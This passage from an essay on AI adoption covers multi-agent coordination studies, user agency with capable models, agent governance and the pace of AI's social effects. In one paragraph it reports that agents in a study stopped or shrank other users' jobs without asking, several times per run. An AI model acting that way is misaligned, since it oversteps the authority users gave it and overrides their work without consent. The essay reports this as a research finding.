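The head of maths can apply Hagmann and colleagues' remedy at no cost. When she reports a good result to the governors, she can tell them that it covers one subject in one year group and doesn't address late alerts to parents or the chatbots on pupils' phones. If she also wants the district to act, she should ask for that in the same meeting.

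### When good local choices combine badly

Changes that work separately can interfere with each other. Suppose eight departments each ask pupils to do an extra 20 minutes of practice by hand every week. Each rule might pass its own trial, because each trial would measure only one subject, but together the rules would take up two hours and forty minutes of pupils' evenings a week.

AI agents have had this kind of problem with shared budgets and calendars. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. In each of its 77 scenarios, which covered four settings, the users' requests competed for something limited. In the clinic setting, for instance, the calendar was full, so an urgent patient could get an appointment only if an agent moved someone else's.

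The table gives results, as a percentage of the best possible outcome, for teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that could message each other.

| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for groups of 4 or 8, but not 16 |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
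| A clinic's calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In the fourth setting, which involved group food orders and travel bookings, a single agent met a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did.

Agents failed for different reasons in different settings. With the computing budget, many did nothing when the team was large. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 never did this, although another Claude model judged which cases counted. The group's total was usually better when agents interfered, so a manager who looked only at the total would approve of the interference.

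Teams sometimes failed even when an agent had the information it needed. In the harder clinic scenarios, facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed such a patient, one agent had all the facts by the end but still hadn't booked the appointment. Opus 5's teams did better in the clinic when their agents couldn't message each other but could still read shared notes on each patient. They succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% in matched runs with messaging.

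The fixes are the best reply to the objection, because most of them kept a separate agent for every user. Paliskara and colleagues told all the clinic's agents to find urgent patients an appointment that day, act on news about a patient whoever it came from, and make the booking before ending the call. For the shared budget, they added a lead agent that told the others which jobs were most valuable. A safety lead similarly helped the teams of programmers that Srinivasan and colleagues studied. For the code queue, Opus 5's agents needed no lead once they all knew the order of priority. For food orders, Paliskara and colleagues found that making agents read their messages before ordering worked better than running a failed order again.

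So people can keep their separate areas, but they need a common rule for whatever they share. The eight departments could agree on a weekly limit for homework and divide it between them. Coordinating like this is much harder for organisations than for simulated agents, because a researcher can give 16 agents a leader by editing a prompt, while 16 schools would have to agree on one.

People can follow the same rule without all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. In some groups, researchers gave all nine agents the same random number, and in others they gave each agent a different one. With two of the models, agents chose each service about equally often under both arrangements, but the groups with different numbers did markedly better. Similarly,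 if every school in a city followed the same advice and sent its struggling pupils to one free tutoring service on Monday evening, many pupils would have to wait, even though each school's choice was sensible on its own.

### Will there be anything left to decide?

The sociologist Mark Carrigan raised a different objection in *The declining potential for agency with LLMs* (June 2026), that more capable models leave their users less to shape. He quotes an earlier essay by Mollick about working with Anthropic's Fable. Mollick had asked for a map, and the model made hundreds of small choices that he neither saw nor understood. He had once compared himself to a wizard casting spells, but now felt "closer to a patron", who pays for a work and judges the result. Carrigan concludes that people can't exercise sustained agency over the new models as they could over those of 2025. Users had to tell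 earlier models what they wanted step by step, which gave them many chances to change direction.

In *Agency and Agents*, written two months after Carrigan's piece, Mollick still thinks that people's choices about how to use or constrain AI "will shape all of our futures". The two positions are compatible, because Carrigan is describing control over how a model does a task, while Mollick is also concerned with whether to hand over the task and within what limits. People who can't direct each step of the work can still choose the task, set a budget and reject the result.

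A Fortune article (2026) uses the same distinction, between what to do and how to do it, to describe how professionals work with AI. Some kept control of both, some gave the AI much of the "how", and some handed over both. None of them let the AI decide what to do while keeping control of how. The article came out before Fable, but it suggests that people who stop choosing their tasks are unlikely to keep control of the details. The head of maths should therefore keep deciding which homework needs AI feedback, even if she no longer tells the model how to write it.

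Limits set in advance matter more for agents that run by themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that an agent keeps following its instructions after the person who wrote them has moved on and the original purpose has gone. They recommend that every agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than it needs, and an expiry date. They also cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents that nobody had approved. The survey was run for a company that sells control tools, so the figure may be too high, but an expiry date takes little effort to set.

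Carrigan's objection is stronger for individual users than for organisations. A teacher who used to improve a model's work by careful prompting may now have little to add, while the head teacher who decides what the model may do has as much power as before. There may be fewer small changes, and more of them will depend on people with formal authority. Those people also have to judge finished work without having seen how it was made, so they will rely more on tests like the maths department's paper quiz.

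### What sets the pace of AI's effects?

Whether local work matters depends partly on what limits AI's effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect models to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome these limits and people who want to protect existing institutions from disruption. The paper builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

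Their main example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether drug testing itself could become faster without becoming less safe. Many people don't get to that question, either confident that AI will cure most diseases anyway or satisfied that the trials will slow it down.

The trial with 515 startups gives their view some support, because firms that learned how others had reorganised their work got more done with the same models. Penda's alerts likewise made little difference until coaching began and the software became more reliable.

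If Kapoor and colleagues are right, people who run schools and clinics have more influence over AI's effects than they might think. But small changes may not be enough, since no single hospital can rewrite the rules for drug trials. Local safeguards can also add up to an obstacle. If a hundred committees can each reject a useful tool, they may block it without any of them having examined it properly. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Anyone who adds a power to stop something should also decide what evidence would allow it to start again.

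In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless the trend breaks, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own development. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test for this regularly by giving agents long, open-ended research projects. In the first round, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. But METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic now improves its models suggests that AI can speed up research well before it can do a whole project alone.

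Faster research wouldn't by itself refute the claim about society, since hospitals could still take years to adopt what the labs invent. Large effects in organisations that had changed nothing would be stronger evidence against Kapoor and colleagues. The ChatGPT Enterprise records contain a hint of this, because use accelerated in every group of firms at once, but they measure use, not results. A fairer test would take similar organisations, only some of which had reorganised their work, and compare how much they gained from a major new model. If both groups gained equally, the model would have mattered more than the reorganisation.
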